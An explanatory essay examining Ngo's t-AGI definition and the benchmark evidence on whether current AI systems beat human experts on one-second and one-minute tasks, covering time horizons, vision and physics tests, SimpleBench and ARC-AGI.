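# Are current AI systems 1-second, 1-minute or 1-hour AGIs?

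## What is a t-AGI, and what would show that a system is one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of mental work that people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Researchers have never agreed on what a system must be able to do to count as AGI. A yes-or-no label is also awkward for systems that do some of this work very well and some of it badly.

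In May 2023 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a graded label in a short post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Instead of one line he used a comparison with people who are short of time. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The clock runs only for the humans. Ngo gave examples of what each level would involve:

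| Level | Tasks on which the system would have to beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Quick trivia questions; basic physical intuition (what happens if I push a string?); recognising objects in images; telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video; common-sense reasoning; simple computer tasks such as blurring an image in Photoshop; justifying an opinion; looking up facts |
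| 1 hour | Problem sets and exams; short articles and blog posts; most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient or giving a legal opinion; therapy; online errands; learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Insightful essays; negotiating business deals; becoming proficient at a new game or new software; developing an app; running scientific experiments; reviewing papers; summarising books |

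A 1-month AGI would found startups, write an operating system and make new scientific discoveries. A 1-year AGI would beat people at more or less everything, because longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be split into pieces that a person can do without holding the whole in mind. To describe abilities beyond any single human, Ngo added a second number, n. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. By "superintelligence" he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

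He judged the systems of spring 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He offered no test results for this. He also admitted a selection effect, because he had thought of the scale two years earlier and would not have published it if he had changed his mind.

Ngo chose time as the scale mainly because staying coherent over a long stretch is hard. Humans still struggle with it, even though evolution, he assumes, selected strongly for it. Language models had struggled too, and he thought there was a principled reason, namely that the longer an episode runs, the further it drifts from anything in the training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and calendar time per attempt, so developers can collect fewer examples. He mentioned that the neural network designs of the day might be bad at long tasks, but he expected fixes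 and put little weight on this.

The argument from evolution is probably the weakest of these. A commenter on the post pointed out that evolution has had only about 50,000 years to select for the coherence an expert needs for months of abstract work, so humans may struggle with it just because that time was short. The cost of training doesn't depend on this point.

The scale implies a forecast. If length is a large part of what makes tasks hard for AI, then AI should become able to do tasks of the same length at around the same time. When pressed, Ngo agreed, saying that AI will not master all one-month tasks at once, but will master them closer together than someone without the framework would expect. If that turns out wrong, "1-hour AGI" will still have a meaning, but readers could infer little from it about whether a system can do any particular hour-long job.

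### What a test has to fix

The definition is a single sentence, and anyone using it as a test would first have to make several decisions.

The largest problem is choosing the tasks, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from. One commenter suggested agreeing on a procedure for having a language model write the task descriptions, which would at least make the choice repeatable. Other definitions of AGI start from psychology instead. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the test batteries that psychologists give to people. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and want separate tests for each.

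Neither of these is a sample of the work people do, and such a sample would differ from both. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, compared nine benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It noted that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks mostly leave out the skills these jobs need.

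Convenience brings biases of its own. Benchmark builders mostly write tasks that models fail today but may manage in a year or two, as METR (2026) acknowledges of its own practice, and this can make AI look worse than it is. They also favour tasks that a program can grade. Developers can train on exactly that kind of task, which pushes the other way. How far the choice can distort the answer is clearest from a case that the research group Epoch AI borrows from Tamay Besiroglu. Had researchers measured task length on chess alone, they would have credited the computers of the early 1990s with tasks of an hour or even a day. (The calculation assumes a rather speculative link between chess rating and thinking time, but the point survives that.)

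A t-AGI test needs a rule for deciding how long a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. It treats searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts the same way. Without a rule like this, a tester could rate a system as a 1-month AGI just by giving it enough short tasks.

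A reader asked Ngo whether "most" means that a system must reach the 99th percentile of experts or the 50th, and on how many of the tasks. Another reader answered 50% for both, which fits the ordinary sense of the word. So a system passes at level t if it beats more than half of the experts on more than half of the tasks. Google DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* framework has a very similar grade with no time limit, "Competent AGI", which *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reports as at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists the framework's higher grades, which require a system to outperform 90%, 99% and finally all people.

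A majority rule allows for jaggedness, meaning that a system can be far above humans on some tasks and below them on others of the same length. Burnell and colleagues are stricter. They say a system that scores below the human median in even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. Under a majority rule, such a system could still be a t-AGI if success depends on the weak faculty in fewer than half of the tasks.

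Jaggedness also means that a system may not reach the levels in order. Ngo's example tasks change with t, from mostly perception at one second to mostly reading and writing at one hour. A system could in principle beat human experts at the one-hour tasks and lose to them at the one-second tasks, if the one-second sample consisted of judgements about images. A stricter reading would keep the tasks fixed and vary only the humans' time. A system that passed at one hour would then generally pass at shorter times too, since experts rarely do worse with more time. But this reading would require asking people to write a legal opinion in one second, which is evidently not what Ngo had in mind.

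The meaning of "beats" also depends on the task. Some tasks have a right answer, but on others, such as summarising a book, quality rises gradually with skill. Ngo expected AI to produce passable summaries of long books soon, but to take significantly longer to beat the summary a median expert would write in a month. A test that only requires an acceptable summary will therefore put a system at a higher level than a test that compares its summary with the expert's.

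Ngo wanted to compare systems with experts rather than laypeople because most people have almost no experience of most tasks. Saying that a system beats "most humans" at programming means little when most humans cannot program. Beyond that, he doubted that the exact threshold would matter. *A Definition of AGI* instead sets the bar at a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could be well past either bar and still do worse than most lawyers on a question of law.

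The word "expert" is loose, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI on chemistry and biology, requires developers to state the number, fields and qualifications of the people in any human baseline. Such details affect how hard a baseline is to match. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, many of them recently at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the human baseline. The better of two people drawn at random from a pool is, on average, at about the 67th percentile of that pool. Matching this baseline is therefore harder than beating "most" experts, if "most" means just over 50%, and the baseline is also noisy because each task had so few attempts.

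The last choice is how much computation the AI may use, which Ngo deliberately left open. He suggested that a principled version would be based on what fraction of the world's computing power the system needs. But he expected that the obstacle would usually be whether a system could do a task at all, and that any system that could do it would almost always need only a negligible share. Evidence from the next two years mostly supports this expectation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of successful AI runs with the cost of paying an engineer about $144 an hour. More than 80% of the runs cost less than a tenth as much as the engineer would have.

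That works less well for a system whose results keep improving as it uses more resources. Such a system has no single level because it may be a 1-hour AGI on one budget and fall short on a smaller one, so the tester has to state the budget. *TasteVal* sets it by giving both sides the same computation, the same amount of time, and even the same AI coding assistant to carry out the experiments they design. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report speed separately. They also advise testing the whole system, including its tools, but concede that the same model will then look more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

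### Byrnes's objection

None of this accounts for what the experts know before the clock starts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this in the comments under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, and it is the most probing criticism there.

The physicist Edward Witten, he wrote, could give one-second answers to many questions in string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time, because he could draw on intuitions built up over many years. A chess grandmaster who looks at a position for one second would easily beat GPT-4. If the 1-second level includes such questions, then no system of 2023 came close to reaching it. Byrnes's own example came from a month or two he had spent on the early design of an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end he had developed his own set of concepts for that one device. If someone proposed a laser with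 lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the effects on performance and possible ways round the new problems, even if nobody had asked that question before. He argued that the month or two of learning mattered, not the second of thinking.

Byrnes suggested two fixes. One was to specify that the human starts out knowing only what is written many times on the internet. The other was to change the scale and measure a task by how many months it would take to train someone who has read the whole internet to do it. This adapts a rule of thumb from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*, which uses a bright graduate instead.

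Ngo disliked the second scale. An untrained graduate can finish a long video game, read and summarise a book, or spend a month planning an event, and the AI of 2023 could do none of these. His answer to the lidar case depends on what the task is. If it is to spend a month on new lidar research, the framework already predicts that it needs a 1-month AGI. If it is to answer the particular questions that this expert has spent a month studying, the comparison is unfair because the questions were chosen to suit the expert. If the questions covered lidar in general, GPT-4 would probably know a fair amount that the expert does not.

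Byrnes tried to avoid the charge of unfairness by proposing that Witten himself pose a question about string theory that no AI could answer, and then answer it. Ngo replied that one could equally ask an AI to pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought this was cheating, because the AI's failure on Witten's question had nothing to do with a time limit. If GPT-4 could not answer in five minutes, he wrote, it probably could not answer in a thousand years. Ngo saw this asymmetry as the point of the scale, which compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

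Their views ended up fairly close. Byrnes said he mainly wanted to resist the suggestion that all one-month tasks are equally hard. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, and he thought AI might manage it soon if it couldn't already. He thought language models would never be able to do a month of original lidar research. That forecast could turn out wrong without affecting his point about measurement.

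I think the fair score is hard to state in a phrase, but Ngo's reply does deal with the 1-second level.

Questions drawn broadly from a field will rarely depend on what one person learned in a month of private study, and a tester can exclude those that do.

Ngo doesn't say in his reply how much of an expert's earlier learning should count toward the time a task takes. Every expert's quick answer rests on years of learning. He doesn't count a doctor's medical training, but he does count the month the lidar engineer spent on one device. The definition gives no rule for the many cases in between, such as a lawyer who has followed one client for ten years.

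This effect has been measured for at least one kind of work. Kwa and colleagues timed maintainers of a METR code repository and skilled outside contractors on real issues from that repository. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and another took 5 and 93 minutes. Both fixes are therefore near the 1-minute level for a maintainer and above the 1-hour level for a contractor. Across the issues compared, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The comparison covered only a handful of issues from one repository, but the gap is far too large to be noise. It also qualifies Ngo's remark that the exact choice of expert would make little difference.

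Testers differ on how much the human experts should know before they start. METR uses low-context humans, meaning skilled people who are new to the project, like a contractor on the first day. *TasteVal* paid its experts to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and gave them only a rough idea of the problem. Either rule is defensible as long as the tester states it. But a system that beats low-context humans given an hour may still lose to an employee given an hour, and employees do most paid work. Epoch AI uses email as an example. Nearly every email takes less than an hour to write, yet an AI often can't write the email that's needed because it lacks context, such as what two colleagues agreed in their last conversation.

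The other remaining question is whether an AI system can do the month of learning itself. One route is to put the month into its context window, the text and images that a model can take into account at once. In an essay on long contexts, Epoch AI estimated that a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million would hold about six hours, and ten billion about eight months. If text and audio are enough, some 40 million tokens might cover several months. Byrnes doubts that the size of the context window is the problem. He holds that knowledge in a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can do things that knowledge in the context window can't, and he asks whether any context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and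 colleagues, 2026), most of the field treats continual learning as a matter of managing context, an approach that largely depends on his being wrong.

### How the weights decide the verdict

Suppose a tester settles all of this and finds that a system beats most experts on 90% of one-hour software tasks and on 40% of other one-hour tasks. Is the system a 1-hour AGI?

If software makes up half of the sample, the system wins on 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% of the tasks. That is most of them, so the answer is yes. If software makes up a tenth of the sample, the same system wins on 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%, and the answer is no. In general, if software's share of the sample is w, the system wins on 40% + 50% × w of the tasks, so the answer is yes only when w is more than one fifth.

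So the disagreement would be over whether software deserves more or less than a fifth of the weight. Ngo's one-hour examples don't mention programming, although "most tasks in white-collar jobs" includes some. Weighting tasks by their share of the economy also suggests a weight below a fifth, since Epoch AI cites an estimate that about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software is only a part of those. On either basis, this imaginary system would probably fall short. Someone interested mainly in whether AI can speed up AI research could reasonably choose a much larger w, but would be measuring something narrower than general ability.

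### Why a time horizon is a different measure

The best-known measurements of AI against human time are METR's time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon is not necessarily a 1-hour AGI. Kwa and colleagues, who credit Ngo with the idea of expressing AI abilities in terms of human time, caution that their forecast of a one-month horizon on software tasks is not a forecast of 1-month AGI.

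The clearest difference is the range of tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied a similar method to other benchmarks in 2025, horizons for science questions and competition maths were close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the software horizon were 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon would be 1 to 2.5 minutes. The figures are old and the method was rough, but a gap this wide shows why results from one domain cannot be assumed to hold in others.

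A horizon also measures a system against a fixed standard, using human time only to set the difficulty of the task, whereas Ngo's definition requires the system to do better than people. A system can meet either standard without meeting the other, because people fail too. Epoch AI points out that human testers in METR's data succeeded on nearly all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. A system with a 50% success rate at both lengths would do much worse than the testers on the four-second tasks and about as well on the one-hour tasks. By the same calculation that METR uses for AI, the human testers had a horizon of only about an hour and a half.

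*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses this to define an alternative measure, the longest task length at which a system is more reliable than the human testers. This measure is closer to the idea of t-AGI, and it grows much faster, doubling every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But it depends heavily on how often the testers failed, and Kwa and colleagues think those failures overstate how often people can't do a task. Their pay scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to better-paid work.

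The 50% in Ngo's definition, on the reading above, is a share of tasks and a share of experts, while the 50% in a horizon is an average chance of success. GPT-5, a 2025 model, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results don't measure how good its successful work was compared with an expert's.

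Both measures count the human's time and ignore the AI's, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works for two hours. The system is usually several times faster than the person. In the worked example, a software horizon is evidence about the 90%, but not about the 40% or w.

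## Do current systems beat experts on one-second tasks?

METR's time horizons begin at about one second. Kwa and colleagues wanted tasks that even models from before 2023 could sometimes do, so they wrote 66 single-step tasks from software developers' work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one three-second task, the test-taker has to pick the shell script from four file names (run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md). Skilled people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at these tasks (95%).

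GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, which is far from enough to make it a 1-second AGI. People make so few mistakes on tasks this short that a system has to be nearly perfect to match them.

### Answering without thinking first

A person with one second gives the first answer that comes to mind. The closest equivalent for a language model is to answer without chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. Ngo's definition allows chain of thought, so a score without it ("no-CoT") is a lower bound on what the system can do.

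In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured how long a task can be before models fail under this restriction. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, knowledge and several safety topics. They used prompts and fixed output formats to stop the models from reasoning before they answered. Some benchmarks included the time humans take on each question, small trials supplied other times, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. The researchers then fitted a curve of success against human time to find each model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

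GPT-5.5's horizon without chain of thought is about 3 minutes. This horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691 days), about half as fast as the trend for software agents that are allowed to reason in writing. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which produced most of the gains since then.

Readers raised two good objections in the discussion under *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. First, many of the human completion times are a model's estimates, not measurements. If the fit uses only measured times, the doubling time hardly changes (349 days), but its uncertainty interval widens, running from 166 days to more than five years. Second, a single benchmark supplies nearly all the questions in the main fit that take people over half an hour. The authors replied that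 leaving out any one benchmark doesn't change their conclusions much. Both problems mainly affect the trend and the estimates for long tasks, and matter less for one-second tasks.

In September 2026 *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the exercise with a newer OpenAI model on 37 of the benchmarks. Some of the results, all without chain of thought:

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
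|---|---|---|
| Physical intuition, posed in words | 99% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Where will someone with a false belief look for an object? | 59% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level exams, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the suite has few long tasks. Its fitted success rate barely falls as tasks get longer, so the length at which it crosses 50% is mostly extrapolation. A plain fit gives 2.5 hours. The researchers didn't believe this, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had mastered, instead of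 adding imaginary ones, gave about 9 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and they note that the UK's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on maths alone.

A reader asked what justified the imaginary failures, and the answer was essentially that Astra already fails at short puzzles such as KenKen, so it would surely fail at some very long tasks. That is plausible, but the exact figure still depends on how many failures were invented. Even so, the rise since GPT-5.5 is probably real. Ward and colleagues had expected about 7 minutes by 2028. Part of the rise may come from a new prompt that told Astra to answer from immediate recall. The older models never had this prompt.

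The choice matters much less at one second. The fitted curve has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and s the steepness. With the imaginary benchmarks, h is 1,122 seconds and s is 0.554, so at t = 1 the curve gives 98%. With only the real benchmarks, h is about 9,000 seconds and s is 0.276, and the curve gives a little over 92%. These figures are on either side of the 95% that people managed on METR's shortest tasks. The questions are different and few of them really take a second, so this is only a rough comparison. It does suggest that on questions posed in words, Astra's first answer is about as reliable as a skilled person's.

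Trivia is probably the clearest win for AI among Ngo's four kinds of task. A model that gets 89% on graduate-level science questions without reasoning first can recall a broader range of facts than any single expert, and an expert couldn't read most of those questions in a second. The evidence is indirect because these runs didn't include people answering under a time limit, but the gap in breadth is large.

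The case that models beat experts is weaker for grammaticality. None of the 37 benchmarks tests whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. Current models very rarely write ungrammatical sentences, which is decent evidence that they can judge ordinary sentences but poor evidence that they can judge the borderline ones linguists argue over. People hardly ever make mistakes on ordinary sentences either, so the result there is probably a tie.

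Models still make odd mistakes when they answer immediately. One reader of the no-CoT study reported that GPT-5.5, asked to count down and replace every multiple of 7 with a word, can't reliably tell which numbers below 100 are multiples of 7, though a numerate adult usually can. Such failures matter little under Ngo's definition, which lets a model work through the arithmetic in writing first.

### Physical intuition in words and on video

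Ngo's example of physical intuition is a question in words about what happens when someone pushes a string. Astra answered 48 out of 48 questions of this kind correctly. There is no human score for comparison, but people could at best have matched Astra's.

The results are different for video. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a viewer notices when objects do something impossible. It uses 1,416 clips of about ten seconds each, made in a game engine. Some show objects behaving normally, and in others an object vanishes, changes shape, jumps from place to place or passes through something solid. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path and should bounce off if there is a brick in the way. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick but impossible with it, so a model can't get the answer from the ball's path alone.

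On the main set of IntPhys 2, people were right 96.4% of the time and the best model 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. That model was V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained to predict what comes next in a video. The best chatbot-style model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6%. The human figure is somewhat inflated because it is a majority vote of three people, but the models' figures are also their best results over many runs. Much of the difficulty seems to come from remembering objects that go out of sight. An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which had simpler scenes, but only 53.8% on IntPhys 2.

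These models are old, so their scores don't show what a system of late 2026 can do. Newer evidence is patchier but supports the same conclusion. *PhysicsLENS* (October 2026) compared models' judgements of AI-generated videos with people's. Asked directly whether a video was physically plausible, many of the models did little better than chance. More targeted questions helped eight of the ten. *PhyGround* (2026) describes individual cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with people. The model gave full marks for gravity to a clip of a thrown frisbee that people gave the lowest mark, and it saw a gross violation in a collision that people found realistic. A small model, PhyJudge-9B, agreed with the people both times. If that holds more widely, training may be able to fix the weakness.

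Current systems score at the ceiling on tests of physical intuition posed in words, but people are probably still well ahead on tests that use video.

### What people see at a glance

The most recent test on images is *HumanSightBench*, published in November 2026. Su, Lin and colleagues collected 2,876 questions about pictures and kept only those that three ordinary adults had each independently answered correctly within 60 seconds, so people score 100% by construction. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the AI systems, at 65.6%.

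After checking that people could answer the questions, the researchers removed the ones that models had already mastered, so the test collects models' weak spots and doesn't measure how often they go wrong on ordinary pictures. However, the 65.6% score is generous, because a model got credit if any of its three tries was right. Models are also improving fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 37.2%.

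Most of the failures fall outside recognising ordinary objects, the task Ngo listed. The test has two groups of questions on basic recognition. Astra correctly answered nine of the ten that ask what something is, and 76 of the 100 that depend on fine differences. Models already outperform people on some perceptual tests. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) examined grouping, the ability to see which separate marks belong together. People scored 71.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 83.8%.

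Current systems are weakest at counting. Astra answered 27.5% of the counting questions correctly even with three tries, and no other model did better. In July, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) had found a similar weakness on a much smaller set of 21 questions, where the best model scored 57% and many scored 30% to 40%. But counting is mostly not a one-second task. For example, one question from Su and colleagues has 106 rings of the right colour, which is too many to count at a glance.

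The same goes for following a line through crossings. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 85 problems of this general sort, such as tracing a rope through a tangle, counting regions in an aerial photo or finding matching shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs got 24.7% to 50.6%. However, the problems take people several seconds of looking back and forth, and the researchers chose them because one glance isn't enough. The results are also from July and include no GPT-6 model. On the 25 line-tracing questions in the November test, GPT-5.6 Sol got 28% and GPT-6 Astra got 84%, so the July results may well be out of date for line tracing.

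Reading clock faces is a popular counterexample, but probably an outdated one. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported the first results of ClockBench, a clock-reading test on which people scored 89.1% and the best model 13.3%. The current leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists no model newer than 2025 and has people at 90.7% and the best model at 39.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a top score of 50.1%. The scores aren't perfectly consistent (Gemini 2.5 Pro has 13.3% in the first report and 18.9% on the leaderboard), but the rise is too large to be an artefact. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so whether the best current systems can read a clock as well as people is an open question.

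Astra's failures on a few pictures that people do take in at once are more telling. Su and colleagues show a cartoon fox whose head faces the viewer while its eyes look left. Astra answered three times that the fox was looking at the viewer. Shown a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, it answered cat, cat and tiger. It also read the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout, apparently because that word fits there. Su and colleagues picked these examples from among the failures, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports an informal test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the top models of 2025 failed, but their geometric reasoning was still at the level of young children.

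### Do the failures outweigh the rest?

People make almost no mistakes on many one-second tasks, so a system can't do noticeably better. If a system had to beat people to pass, every system would fail at this level, however good it was. It seems more sensible to count a tie as a pass.

The people whose scores are given above also had far more than a second. Su and colleagues let their reviewers zoom in and take up to a minute, and the viewers of the physics clips watched for about ten seconds. With one second, people would do worse, especially at counting and tracing, so many of the models' worst results don't count at the 1-second level. The results for judging where someone is looking, spotting a hidden figure and noticing that a falling object moves wrongly still count.

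How much these matter depends on how much of the sample is visual. A system that equals or beats experts on 95% of the questions posed in words but loses on every visual question still passes if visual questions make up less than 47% of the sample. If it equals or beats experts on 30% of the visual questions, which seems cautious given the results on objects and grouping, that limit rises to 69%.

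Current systems pass on Ngo's list of four examples, because only one of them has to be visual. If the tester used video for physical intuition, half of the list would be visual, but current systems would still pass if they beat experts on at least a few of the visual questions. A sample of the one-second judgments people make in an ordinary day would be harder, because most of those are about faces, gestures and moving objects. Such a sample could easily be more than 69% visual, in which case current systems might well fail. However, Ngo's references to "cognitive tasks" and "experts" suggest that he had something closer to his list in mind.

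His verdict on the systems of 2023 also holds up only in part. Extrapolating back from GPT-5.5 with the 373-day doubling time gives a no-CoT horizon of about 23 seconds in spring 2023, well over one second. But he was probably too generous about vision. GPT-4o, released a year later, scored 53.8% on the physics videos, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

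## Do current systems beat experts on one-minute tasks?

Ngo thought the systems of spring 2023 were close to this level. His one-minute tasks are answering questions about short texts and videos, common-sense reasoning, simple computer tasks, looking up facts and justifying an opinion.

People were far ahead on three tests of roughly this length in 2024 or 2025, but the best models have since overtaken them. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* uses trick questions about everyday situations, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) uses abstract puzzles on coloured grids, and *OSWorld* (2024) uses routine tasks on a real computer. People are still well ahead on *Video-MME-v2* (2026), which consists of questions about internet videos. The latest scores below come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), ARC Prize's *Results*, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) and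 *WeMM-Video* (2026).

| Test | Who the people were | People | Earlier AI score | Latest AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | Nine native English speakers with school-level maths | 83.7% | 41.7% (o1-preview, 2024) | 86.6% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Members of the public | About 53% at most | Under 5% (spring 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| OSWorld | Computer science students new to the software | 72.4% | 12.2% (April 2024) | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5, August 2026) |
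| Video-MME-v2 | "Human experts" | 90.7 | 49.4 (Gemini 3 Pro, April 2026) | 55.6 (November 2026) |

The 2024 scores suggest that Ngo was too generous. A year after his post, the best AI agent (a language model that can use tools and take many steps) completed only one in eight of the OSWorld chores. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was stronger than anything available in spring 2023, got fewer than half of the trick questions right.

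None of the published descriptions mentions a one-minute limit for people, although Ngo's definition requires one. People would do worse with a limit. The OSWorld students took a median of 112 seconds per task, so in one minute they would have finished fewer than half of the tasks and scored below 50%. But most of these people were not experts, and experts would do better. The difference is small for trick questions and abstract puzzles, since hardly anyone is an expert in them, but it could be large for computer use.

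### The gears problem and other trick questions

Ngo's example of common-sense reasoning was a gear puzzle from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubted that language models could reason about the physical world. In its best-known version, seven gears stand in a ring, and each meshes with its two neighbors. If someone turns gear 3 clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn?

Two meshed gears turn in opposite directions. If gear 3 turns clockwise, gear 4 must turn anticlockwise, gear 5 clockwise, gear 6 anticlockwise and gear 7 clockwise. But going the other way round the ring, gear 2 must turn anticlockwise, gear 1 clockwise and gear 7 anticlockwise. Gear 7 can't do both, so the ring jams, as does any ring with an odd number of gears. Someone who knows the rule but applies it only from gear 3 up to gear 7 will confidently answer "clockwise".

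In March 2023, GPT-4 reportedly got the puzzle wrong when a user just asked it, but right when the user told it to think step by step and added that the question came from LeCun, who was dubious of AIs like it. This suggests that the model could do the reasoning but didn't do it unprompted, though one success could be luck. The puzzle then circulated so widely that its answer is probably in newer models' training data, so it is no longer very informative as a test. A useful test needs many new questions of the same kind.

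SimpleBench is an attempt at this. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, with some wording meant to mislead. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on an earlier version of the SimpleBench leaderboard in November 2025. Claude Fable 5 later scored 81.9%, still less than people score, and the test's makers took this as confirmation that memorised knowledge isn't always enough to answer basic questions. Those results were out of date by 8 September, when Tabbit, a browser company, copied the leaderboard. Its copy lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

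The human score of 83.7% is based on 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and differences between people would widen that, so a 3-point lead is best read as a tie. People miss about one question in six, which leaves room for a model to do clearly better, but none had by September. Still, the models' rise from 41.7% in two years is far outside the margin, and they are no longer behind ordinary people on this kind of question.

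### Abstract puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests are harder to pass from memory. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill in every enclosed area. The tasks rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as what counts as an object. Models usually get the grids as numbers, so the tests measure reasoning more than vision.

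Estimates of how long these puzzles take people vary a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives averages of about 30 seconds for a task from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and 5 minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2. But *H-ARC* (2024) timed people on two sets of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and found averages of 4 minutes 19 seconds and 6 minutes 39 seconds. Those times include drawing the answer click by click, which probably explains part of the gap. For ARC-AGI-2, the test's own paper reports a median of 2.3 minutes per grid attempted. Both versions are therefore near the one-minute level, though ARC-AGI-2 is probably somewhat above it.

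AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 from its release in 2019 until 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the usual human baseline is just two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. Less select groups do much worse. Online workers, for example, averaged 64% on one of the public sets. Ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now share the top score of 98.5%, which suggests that they all fail the same one or two tasks.

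ARC-AGI-2 has a better human study. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, brought in 407 people for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. It lists its human panel at 100%, which means that at least two people solved each task, though nobody is known to have solved them all.

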